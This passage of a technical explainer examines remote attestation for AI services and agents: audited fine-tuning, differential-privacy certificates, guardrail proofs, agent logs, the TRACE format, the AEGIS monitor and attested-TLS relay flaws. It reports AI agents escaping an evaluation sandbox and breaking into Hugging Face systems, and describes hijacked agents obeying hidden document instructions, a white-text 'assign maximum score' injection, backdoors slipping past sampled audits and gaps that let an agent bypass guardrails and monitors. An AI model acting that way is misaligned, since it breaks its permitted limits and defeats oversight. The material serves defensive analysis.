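2. During training, the provider saves the numbers that cross the edges of each block, and the weights at regular intervals. It sends the hashes to the client.
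3. When training is over, the client picks some blocks at random.
4. A TEE at the provider loads those blocks, checks the saved numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The client learns only whether they agree.

The provider computes the hashes itself, but if it cheats, at least one block's recomputed result will differ from the saved one. This is because each block's output must match the next block's input, and the chain starts from the published base model and the client's own data.

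For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, recording increased the training time for 2,048 samples from 63 to 76 seconds and took up 146 gigabytes of storage. Checking one block took 48 seconds. With 16 samples per step and 32 layers, the grid has at least 128 blocks, so a single TEE would need about 1.7 hours to check them all. That is why the client checks only a sample. Jin and colleagues calculated how often this would catch various kinds of cheating:

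| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half of the training steps | 5% at random | 99.3% |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the samples with malicious ones | 20% at random | 35.9% |
| The same | 10%, all where the data enters | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% at random | 50.0% |

The 97.8 per cent figure seems to assume that the client checks 10 per cent of all blocks, which would be most of the 16 blocks where data enters. The last row matters most for safety. A provider that skips work leaves traces across the grid, but someone who plants a backdoor may need to alter only one block, and the chance of detection then equals the share of blocks the client checks. The client must also keep its choice of blocks secret until the provider has sent the hashes, or the provider could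 cheat in the blocks that won't be checked.

Different chips round numbers differently, so the TEE has to allow for small discrepancies. AFTUNE can audit a model's answers in the same way as its training, but with a common 16-bit number format, the allowance was wide enough to hide changes that flipped the model's answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits.

A clean audit shows that the provider trained on the files the hospital supplied, including any mistakes in them. The audit doesn't keep those files confidential, because the training runs on ordinary GPUs whose operator can read them.

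### Computing an epsilon instead of stating one

The hospital may also worry that the fine-tuned model will repeat details from individual letters. Differential privacy limits this, and a token could simply state an epsilon. A measured training program can do better, because the epsilon follows from settings the program controls. The usual method limits how far any one example can pull the weights and then adds random noise. The pull of one example is called its gradient, and the limit is C:

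`clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of gradient)`

`update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / number of examples in the batch`

If C is 1, the program scales a letter's gradient of length 4 down to a quarter of its length. The program has C, the amount of noise, the share of letters in each batch and the number of steps, so it can compute epsilon and a second number, delta. An epsilon for this method is incomplete without its delta, which allows for a small additional probability on top of epsilon's limit.

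Noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to leave it out and claim the epsilon anyway. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) compares three ways to prevent this. The simplest is to run all the training in a processor's TEE, but this slowed language model training by a factor of 8.0 to 9.2. Alternatively, an ordinary GPU can compute the gradients and the TEE can add the noise. But a dishonest trainer could secretly train a second model without differential privacy and send the TEE forged gradients that steer the official model towards it.

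Their own design keeps the random numbers, the noise and the official copy of the model in the TEE, and repeats a random sample of the GPU's work there. Training took 4.4 to 14.9 per cent longer than ordinary private training. Like AFTUNE, the design catches frequent cheating but can miss rare cheating. In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, forging fewer than 50 steps brought the trainer little or no benefit and leaked nothing measurable, though they note that other attacks might do better. The mathematical guarantee assumes that every step followed the rules, so a certificate based on sampling gives a somewhat weaker guarantee than its stated epsilon. Newer GPUs with their own TEEs could avoid this compromise by protecting the whole training run.

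Attestation also doesn't show that a program computes the right thing. Duddu and colleagues note that implementations of differential privacy may have bugs, and that attestation confirms only that the program used the method, not that the program or its guarantee is correct. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. An epsilon of 0.5 per letter limits the influence of one letter to a factor of 1.65. For a patient with ten letters in the file, the limit is 1.65 to the tenth power, or about 148 (ignoring delta), which is hardly any protection. The program would sign the same 0.5 whether a record is a letter or a patient, so the hospital should ask which it is.

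### A grant application from start to finish

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) follows data through a whole workflow, in which a public agency uses a language model to give grant applications a preliminary score and a human panel makes the decision. The agency keeps the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but applicants want to know that the agency used the model and rubric it had approved. Nobody has built the proposed system yet, so there are no measurements of how well it works or what it costs.

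The agency's ordinary server first hashes the submitted file. It then strips out metadata and hidden text, since an applicant might have written "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page, and hashes the cleaned text. A TEE starts with a measured model, rubric and prompt. An outside verifier compares the measurement with a manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency has signed and placed in a public log. The TEE checks the cleaned text against its logged hash, adds the prompt and rubric, runs the model and signs a record. Not everyone can check every item in it:

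| Item in the record | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the submitted file | The applicant, by hashing their own copy |
| Hash of the cleaned text | An auditor who has the file and repeats the cleaning |
| Hash of the full input to the model | An auditor who may see the secret prompt and rubric |
| Measurement of the model, rubric and prompt | Anyone, against the manifest, but only as hashes |
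| Scores and comments, with their hash | Anyone who holds the record |
| Time of the evaluation | Anyone, from the timestamp service's signature |

An applicant who obtains the record can confirm that it names their file, that the approved configuration ran and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. In Bicakci's diagram, however, the agency sends the record to an auditor who handles appeals, while the applicant receives a score report. An applicant with only the report would depend on the auditor for these checks.

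Cleaning is the weakest step because it happens outside the TEE. The TEE receives the cleaned text but never the original file, so it signs whatever hash the agency supplies for the original. If someone at the agency deleted the paragraph with the applicant's best results during cleaning, the record would contain the correct hashes of the submitted file and the shortened text, and all five checks that Bicakci lists for outsiders would pass. He expects an auditor to catch this by confirming that the cleaning followed the rules, but that isn't one of the five checks. Moving the cleaning into the TEE would be a more direct remedy. Bicakci also promises a report of everything suspicious found during cleaning, but his formula for the signed record omits it.

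Bicakci acknowledges that none of this makes the scores fair. He cites research in which language models' scores for proposals varied with framing, length and signs of the applicant's institution. If the approved model marks down small universities, it will do so in every evaluation, and every record will still pass verification. The rubric may be flawed too, and applicants can't challenge criteria they aren't allowed to read. The agency also writes the manifest that defines the approved configuration, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. The records could still help someone who suspects bias, because an auditor who compared a few thousand of them would know that nobody had altered the scores.

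### Keeping letters and deleting them

Attestation of the hospital's summarising service, together with a review of the code, can establish that the measured service has no way to store a letter or send it elsewhere. It does not cover copies of the letter or summary held outside the service. Before a letter reaches the service, there is already a copy on the office computer where somebody typed it, probably another in last night's backup, and perhaps one in a mail archive. The summary, which may contain the diagnosis and the dose, goes into the patient's record and perhaps to a general practitioner.

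A retention promise in a token is much weaker than a measurement of reviewed code. If an engineer turns on request logging to trace a fault, a token that lists retention as "none" doesn't change, and the hospital's software keeps sending letters. If the hospital instead relies on reviewed code, and the measurement covers the logging setting, the measurement changes and the software stops sending them.

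A promise to delete data after 24 hours is harder to enforce than a promise to store nothing, because the service has to act later. A service that keeps letters for a day must still be running when the day ends, but the operator can switch it off after 23 hours or copy the encrypted disk beforehand. The program may also have to rely on the host for the time. Disk keys that the machine never saves, as in Apple's PCC nodes, would help, because switching the machine off would make even the copied disk unreadable.

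The signed records that bind inputs to outputs can leak information about the data. If the hospital's letters follow a template in which only the name and the dose vary, someone who obtains a record could hash every likely version until one matches the hash in the record. To prevent this, the program can add a long random number to each letter before hashing it and give that number only to the hospital.

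No program can verify that no copy of a file exists. An attested program could read a disk and confirm that it is empty, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the program cannot tell whether there are copies on other disks. Deletion is harder still if the provider has trained a model on the letters, because erasing the files does not change the weights. Auditors have tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data, but Duddu and colleagues consider such tests unreliable. The provider could retrain from the original base model on a file without the letter and attest the run. That would give the hospital good evidence about the new model, but the old one might still be on a server.

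## What can be attested about an AI agent

A summarising service only returns text, but an agent can act on it. Suppose the hospital lets the provider's agent look up a patient's earlier results, write the summary and send it to the general practitioner. The agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model, which replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database search. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the text before calling the model again. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on several parts, and a measurement taken at start-up covers some of them much better than others.

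| Part | In the hospital's agent | Coverage by a start-up measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The loop that connects the model to the tools | Usually complete |
| Model | Chooses the next step | Possible if the measured machine loads the weights |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, such as which addresses are allowed | Only if the provider builds it into the measured image |
| Tools | The patient database and the mail program | The list at most, since the tools often run on other machines |
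| Memory | Notes from earlier letters | None after the first change |
| Permissions | A database account and the right to send mail | Usually none, because other systems grant them |

Cohere's start-up measurements, for example, would cover a prompt or tool list only if it was part of the measured configuration or workload. *Agent Manifest SDK*, a software kit for describing agents in signed documents, lists ten items that define an agent, including the prompt, the tool descriptions, the approved state of the memory and the chain of delegation from a person to the agent. The manifest contains a hash for a model that runs locally, but only a version for one accessed through another company's service.

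A signed manifest doesn't show that the agent still uses the prompt listed in the manifest. In the kit's example, the checker compares the manifest's prompt hash with a hash that the caller supplies, and the manifest is valid for 90 days. If the provider edits the prompt on the second day, the old manifest still has a valid signature. The hospital would need a measured program that loads only the prompt listed in the manifest.

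Such a rule is inconvenient because prompts and tool lists change more often than the program does. A provider might release a new version of the program monthly, edit the prompt weekly and add or change a tool every few days. If one measurement covered all of these, the hospital would have to approve several new values a week. Tools can also change without the provider's involvement. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, files and other services. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that anyone can host a tool server and that tool definitions go straight to the model. A tool's owner could change what the agent does by rewording the tool's description, and the agent's machine would still report the same measurement.

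The measured program could instead hash each prompt and tool list as it loads them and add the hashes to the evidence. The hospital could then approve the program once and apply a different rule to the prompt, such as requiring a named reviewer to sign it. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) similarly separates evidence into three layers, for the platform, the static software image and behaviour at run time.

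### Proving that a guardrail ran

Many developers won't show their prompts to customers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to leave the agent private and measure only a public guardrail around it. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break a rule. The procedure works like this:

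1. The developer chooses an open-source guardrail and places it in a wrapper, a public program through which all the agent's messages must pass.
2. A TEE loads the wrapper and measures it, including the guardrail and its settings.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the TEE. This happens after the measurement, so the agent isn't part of it.
4. A user sends a question, and the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail to produce an answer.
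5. The TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source, and hashes the question and answer again.

`proof = sign(measurement of wrapper, H(question, answer))`

The design also allows a proof that covers only the answer. Such a proof is weaker, because a developer could present the answer to one question as the answer to another.

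Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. In their demonstration, the agent answered messages on Telegram, and users could ask it for a proof at any time. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which splits an answer into factual claims and checks them by web search.

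The checks were tested by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect these changes, so the tests mainly show that the implementation compares all the values it needs to. This is useful to confirm because the verifier in Sokolov's experiment skipped one such comparison.

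The next table gives the average times for the guardrails and for the agent's answers.

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user 5 milliseconds. The times varied a lot between questions, so the percentages are rough. An extra second is tolerable for someone chatting with a bot. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that can run the agent. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference arises because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory, which requires a bigger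 machine.

### What the guardrail misses

The guardrail itself made many mistakes. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, which means that 59 per cent of the texts it flagged were really unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, so it caught 54 per cent of the unsafe texts. The F1 score combines the two:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56`

The guardrail would let through 46 out of 100 unsafe texts, and each resulting answer could come with a valid proof. Loki did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false claims and 0.67 on true ones.

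The models also ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the wrapper sent its Llama Guard 3 queries to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to models. The measurement covered the code that requested a safety verdict but not the model that produced it, so the proof couldn't show whether the model had been substituted. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but they leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

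The design doesn't try to keep questions and answers secret from the agent's developer, because the developer typically handles the messages anyway. This would be a more immediate problem for the hospital, because a valid proof wouldn't show who had read a patient's letter.

The private agent could also undermine the proof if it could run commands inside the enclave to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text, such as a prompt, as the private part. This would exclude agents whose developers want to keep their code secret.

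They warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as a proof of safety. The guardrail has to be public for users to check its measurement, so a malicious developer can study its weaknesses too. They propose that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends, since most people can't judge a guardrail from its source code. This would at least prevent a developer from choosing an especially weak filter and advertising the proof that it ran. But the community would have to keep its recommendations up to date, and it would need performance figures for the sort of text the agent handles, because a guardrail that is good at spotting insults may be useless for spotting wrong medication doses.

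### A log is still a self-report

The hospital would also want to know what the agent did, for example which patient records it opened and where it sent the summary. Developers already keep logs of this. Sokolov starts from the weakness of such logs: the software that performs an action also writes every field of the record. A signature shows that the record came from someone with the software's key, but the software could have been altered before it wrote anything.

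His draft therefore links each record to attestation evidence about the platform. If the measurement covers the recorder, the hospital can find out which program wrote the record, but it can't conclude that the record is true. Suppose the agent sends a summary, the mail server returns an unusual error, and the recorder misreads this as success and records "delivered". The recorder is the approved program and nobody has tampered with the log, but the practice never received the summary.

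Sokolov's main example is a payment. A person approves a mandate that lets an agent pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. When the agent's payment instruction is about to take effect, a recorder writes down hashes of the mandate, the instruction and the payment service's response, with a reference to the current platform evidence. The verifier appraises the platform and the software. Whoever relies on the record then has to make a separate set of checks:

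- The mandate is valid, and the supplier and amount fall within it.
- The hashes match the instruction and the result that the relying party has itself observed.
- Nobody has used the action's identifier before.
- The attestation result still applies.

Sokolov wants systems to report the platform's attestation result separately from the payment's status, which is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". In one test that he specifies but has not yet run, someone pairs the payment with a different mandate. The platform's result could still be affirming, because the machine is running the right software, but the payment would be unauthorised.

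The second check in the list provides the best evidence of what happened because it uses information from outside the agent's software. If the agent's record contains the response "paid", the supplier or the bank can confirm that the money arrived. Without such confirmation, Sokolov treats a reported success as a claim by the application.

Logs can also be incomplete. Developers often link records in a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, so that later edits can be detected. Sokolov notes that a chain alone doesn't stop someone from cutting off the end or showing different versions to different people. Khare, writing about a recorder called AgentTrace, adds that a recorder can't log an event it never receives. An MCP proxy, for instance, can record only the requests that pass through it. If the hospital receives an intact chain of 40 actions, it can't infer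 that the agent took only 40.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for such logs, which would make them easier to compare. The format covers messages, tool calls and reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts). A signature on a reasoning trace can show that nobody has changed the text since it was signed, but not that the text reflects how the model reached its decision.

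### TRACE and the claims for it

Several large companies now back a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, introduced it in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as the other developers, though TII (2026) describes Microsoft only as a supporter. The project's organisation seems unsettled. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

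The developer preview, *TRACE v0.1*, includes an example of a record for an agent that processes payments. Its main fields have quite different kinds of support:

| Field | Content in the example | Basis for believing it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | An AMD SEV-SNP platform and its measurement | The processor's signature |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, with the mode "enforce" | A measured program that loads and applies them |
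| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | The log of the program that handled the calls |
| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights | A measured program, if it loads the weights itself |
| Data class | "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
| Appraisal | "affirming", with links to the verifier and its policy | That policy |

The model in the example is a version of Claude. Its developer, Anthropic, doesn't publish the weights, so a company using the model through Anthropic's service couldn't compute the hash itself. The example is only an illustration, but in practice such a field would often contain a value somebody had copied from elsewhere.

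*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, by TRACE's lead, Siddique (2026), explains how cMCP, TRACE's reference software, produces records. The agent sends its tool calls to cMCP, a gateway that runs inside a TEE, instead of directly to the tools. The gateway checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The attestation evidence includes a hash of the policy, and the gateway adds every call to a protected log.

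This improves on an ordinary gateway, whose administrator could switch the policy without telling anyone. *cMCP*, the software's own description, makes the same comparison. But a record from the gateway covers only which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy was loaded. Siddique writes that the record doesn't prove that the policy is the right one, and that attestation of the tool server is still to come. If the hospital's agent asks a database for a patient's allergies, the record can show that the policy allowed the request, but not that the database returned the right patient's allergies.

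The gateway signs one record per session by default, and one per call only if the operator configures this. It can run without special hardware, but then no hardware signature backs the record. A hospital that receives a TRACE record therefore has to check the platform field before relying on anything else in it.

Some of TRACE's backers claim much more for it. In the announcement by OPAQUE (2026), chief executive Aaron Fulkerson says that people can control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". In the same announcement, Mahesh Wagh of AMD says that organisations get evidence of how their AI "behaved once in production". Wagh's statement in the Linux Foundation's announcement, published the same day, mentions only runtime evidence that travels with the workload. Fulkerson's claim is roughly right for the calls that went through the gateway, but wrong for the effects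 of those calls and for anything the agent did by another route.

OPAQUE cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE correctly concludes that a written sandbox configuration doesn't prove what a system did. But if an agent escapes by a route that bypasses the gateway, the gateway's record won't contain what happens next.

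In *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, Mboizi (2026) reports that, according to the project's documentation, TRACE doesn't record a model's internal chain of thought and should be one layer in a broader security design. Mboizi adds that a record doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. The fields support these descriptions better than they support the executives' statements.

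### Agents that rely on other agents

Agents increasingly pass work to one another. Suppose the hospital's own agent, A, sends a letter in Polish to the provider's summarising agent, B, and B passes it to a translation agent, C, at a third company. Even if A has checked B's attestation evidence and B has checked C's, A doesn't necessarily have good grounds to trust C.

B may have applied a laxer policy than A would. It might accept a machine with debugging switched on because its other customers send only restaurant menus and don't care who reads them. B may also trust C for a different purpose. If B tested C and found its translations accurate, A still doesn't know whether C keeps copies. And if B only reports that C passed, A has only an asserted claim, since the measurement of B's program doesn't include C's.

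A can get better grounds for trusting C in two ways. B could forward C's evidence for A to appraise under its own policy. Or A could rely on a reviewer who has read B's program and found that it sends letters only to agents that pass a particular policy. If that policy is strict enough for patient letters, B's measurement gives A a reason to trust C, as long as the program runs as written. Either way, A needs to know what was checked at the second step, and the same applies if C passes the letter on to a fourth agent.

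In practice, the checks are often much weaker. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) notes that when agents pass work along automatically, the next agent is chosen solely on its own description of its abilities. An agent can declare one ability and do something else, and nothing in the chain detects it. The company's tool, AgentTrust, gives agents artificial test tasks and examines traces of their actions. Such tests can reveal that a translation agent doesn't translate, which an attested hash of its program would not.

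### Watching what the agent does

AEGIS, a system for shared research computers, takes record-keeping away from the agent. Li, Niu and colleagues (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026) designed it to counter what they call the hijacked authorised agent. In this scenario, a researcher gives an agent access to her files, and the agent reads a document containing hidden instructions and follows them using her permissions. The agent's program hasn't changed and its credentials are valid, so neither a start-up measurement nor a login check would detect the problem.

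AEGIS compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of what is allowed for its particular job. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time, memory, and the flow of data between projects and agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

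A monitor on each computer hooks into the kernel and records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to an address or starts a program. By default, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier once a second. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

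Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left by another user's job on the same computer, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to move data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median detection delay was about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval.

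| Reporting interval | Median delay before detection | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.439% |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.039% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.0039% |

On recorded traces of the same four kinds of attack, three simpler defences each detected two, and a method that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions in six workflows. With so few actions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent per action, even if the actions were independent and typical.

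The attacks are also a weak test because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence. In the controlled version of the compromised-tool attack, AEGIS succeeded only with a list of known injection patterns switched on. Li and colleagues describe this list as optional, and it's off by default. The definition of what was allowed wasn't enough in that test, although they present AEGIS as a system that relies on such a definition instead of looking for known attacks.

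AEGIS also detects violations only after they begin. In the real trials, 50 to 519 bytes left before detection. That is a tiny part of a genomics dataset, but 500 bytes can hold a patient's name, diagnosis and medication. The hospital would need to block forbidden messages before they leave, which Li and colleagues suggest for selected resources.

AEGIS supplements attestation with an observer outside the agent. A hijacked agent can write false entries in its own log, but the kernel still handles every file it opens. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler are sound, and say that AEGIS can't protect against an attacker who controls the kernel. Remote attestation could support part of this assumption by measuring the kernel and monitor at start-up. The hospital would then have evidence that an approved observer was watching the agent, along with the observer's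 record of what the agent did.

The observer can count the bytes that an agent sends to its language model but can't read them, because the connection is encrypted. An agent that stays within the files, addresses and data volume its profile allows can still put the wrong patient's results in a summary. Li and colleagues call the profile the main limitation, because only what it forbids counts as a violation. They recommend that a person review the profile wherever security matters.

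### Intent and authority

Li and colleagues criticise existing defences for checking identity but not intent. AEGIS comes closer to checking intent, but it still compares actions with a written profile, which can differ from what someone wanted. Suppose a doctor wants an agent to send a summary to a patient's new general practitioner, but the letter still contains the old one's address. The agent sends the summary to that address, which is on the approved list. Every part of the agent has the expected hash, the guardrail finds nothing unsafe, and the log is accurate. These checks miss the mistake because the doctor never recorded which practice she meant.

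People can at least write down and sign the authority they give to an agent. One draft on the IETF's website treats identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust as five separate layers. Another draft there uses one signed token to identify an agent and a second to show which person authorised it and through whom. With such tokens, the hospital's database could refuse an agent that has passed attestation but has no authority to see a particular patient's results.

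The signature on an authorisation doesn't show that the doctor was entitled to give the agent access to those results, or that she read the request before approving it. It also doesn't show whether she has since withdrawn her approval. If she leaves the hospital, the authorisation she signed earlier still has the same hash. The database therefore has to check with the hospital, at the time of each request, whether the authorisation is still valid.

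## Which machine, at what moment, with which key

Attestation evidence can go out of date while its signature stays valid, much as a doctor's authorisation can. The premise of genuineness requires the evidence to be true and to describe the current state of the machine that will receive the letters. Evidence with a valid signature can still be weeks old, come from a different machine, or have been signed with a stolen key.

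### The age of the evidence

NVIDIA presents the usual one-time attestation at start-up as an advantage because it adds no delay to individual requests. However, the report the hospital receives can be older than it looks. If the summariser starts on 1 March and the hospital connects on 20 March, the report could already be 19 days old.

| Event | Time | What limits its age |
|---|---|---|
| The machine measures its software | 1 March, 06:00 | A restart, or software that measures again |
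| The processor signs the report | 20 March, 09:00 | The hospital's nonce |
| The verifier issues its result | 20 March, 09:01 | The result's expiry time |
| The hospital sends the day's last letter | 20 March, 17:00 | The hospital's own rule on how long to rely on a result |

The designers of one protocol concede in slides on the IETF website that complete freshness would require the TEE to repeat its measurement, which they leave out of scope. Sokolov adds that whoever relies on a result must decide separately whether it still applies, and that the looser of the two time limits determines overall freshness. If the verifier requires a new nonce but the hospital accepts results for a day, the hospital may act on day-old evidence.

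Neither the unmodified verifier scheme in Sokolov's test nor the software he had built around it compared nonces. He advises applications to refuse the evidence if their verifier cannot compare them. Keylime, an open-source tool that monitors machines through their TPMs, had a related fault. According to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, its nonce was written into the program. If every challenge contains the same nonce, an old answer remains correct indefinitely.

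*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists another case from August 2026. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data, could accept evidence from AMD machines even when the evidence's custom data field was empty or missing. In the platform's design, this field contains a hash of the nonce and the server's public key, so evidence without the hash is not tied to either.

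Such mistakes are easy to overlook because a machine that sends a fresh report passes whether or not the verifier compares the nonce. To find them, a tester has to submit an old report and check whether the verifier rejects it.

*Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating attestation during long connections, because evidence from the start of a connection cannot guarantee the machine's state for the rest of it. A hospital could request new evidence before it uploads each batch of letters, or a database could request it from an agent before a sensitive action.

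If the hospital checks every ten minutes, a change can go unnoticed for up to ten minutes. A change that the machine recorded in a TPM register will still show at the next check, even if somebody has undone it. But more frequent checks do not reveal changes that the machine never measures, such as an edit to an unhashed script.

### Evidence from a different machine

Web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). This protocol begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves with a certificate that it owns its name. A server that an intruder has taken over can still present a valid certificate, so attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the handshake.

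*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warns of relay attacks, in which a compromised machine claims properties that belong to another machine. For example, an attacker's server between the hospital and the summariser could forward the hospital's nonce to the genuine summariser and return the genuine evidence. The signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct, but if nothing in the evidence identifies the connection, the hospital may send its letters to the attacker.

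The attacker can then pass each letter to the genuine service and return a correct summary, so the hospital notices nothing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. An attacker can use a live protected environment that the client's policy accepts, or copy the secret that lets the genuine service receive data.

Binding is meant to make evidence useless on any connection except the one it was produced for. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a protocol checker similar to Tamarin, to analyse seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake. They found that none of the seven prevented relay.

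| Material in the signed report | Products and drafts that use it |
|---|---|
| The client's ordinary TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, in its earlier design |
| A separate nonce for attestation | None named |
| A value computed from the start of the handshake | None named |
| The server's public key | None named |
| The attestation nonce and the handshake value | None named |
| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated design |
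| All of the last three | An early draft of a TLS extension |

The methods fail under different conditions. An attacker can forward a nonce without stealing anything. If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. That key could leak through a flaw in the hardware or the program, or someone outside the TEE might have a copy because they created it and loaded it at start-up.

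The hospital's exchange relies on the same condition. An attacker who relays its encrypted letters can read them only with the private key.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, traces the problem to timing, since the evidence leaves the server before the key that will encrypt the client's data exists. An alternative is to attest immediately after the handshake:

1. The hospital and the server complete an ordinary handshake, and each computes the same value from the connection's secret.
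2. The server has its processor sign a report that includes this value.
3. The hospital compares the value in the report with its own and sends letters only if they match.

An attacker in the middle has two connections with two different secrets. If the hospital computes 41 on its connection to the attacker, and the genuine summariser computes 88 on its connection to the attacker, the genuine report contains 88 and the hospital rejects it. If the attacker passed all the traffic through untouched, the values would match, but the attacker couldn't read the letters.

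A practical drawback of this approach is that the connection opens before attestation is complete. Mihalcea and colleagues require the application to send nothing else until the check is finished. If a programmer forgets that rule, the application would send letters to an unattested server.

### The disclosure and the replies

The catalogue entry CVE-2026-33697 covers a narrower flaw than the study. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI as affected, on both Intel and AMD machines, and rates the severity 7.5 out of 10. The attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, this requires physical access or an advanced attack through side channels or the processor's speculative execution. Sardar and colleagues say that such designs fail even without physical access, which is compatible with OffSeq's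 account because some side-channel attacks run entirely in software.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding. They acknowledge that their protocol depends entirely on the private key staying secret, and that attestation adds no protection once the key leaks. They add that an attacker would have to both break the TEE's isolation and intercept the network connection. The developers plan first to tie the evidence more closely to the handshake, and later to look into attestation after the handshake.

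Other organisations responded over the summer, according to Sardar and colleagues' timeline. The Consortium archived its test implementation on 22 July, and the draft TLS extension was withdrawn by its authors the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July, although the researchers still list Contrast as vulnerable. Privasys, which makes software for TEEs, moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. The researchers also consider Meta's updated design vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the affected Meta product as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp.

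Meta had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit its system, but the reviewers did not find the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the reviewers had not used formal methods. A conventional code review can easily miss this sort of flaw, because each program may follow its specification exactly while the protocol as a whole is unsafe.

The advisories cover several different problems. According to one of the most severe, rated between 9.0 and 10.0, Contrast's automatically generated policies do not detect every substituted software image. Judging by its title, the flaw is in what the policy checks, so better binding would not fix it.

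The IETF chartered a working group on these protocols, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), in October 2025. By late September 2026, the group had adopted one document, on security goals and use cases, according to IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. The competing protocols, for attestation during and after the handshake, were still individual proposals. At the group's March meeting, 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll had not read the latest draft for attestation during the handshake, according to IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

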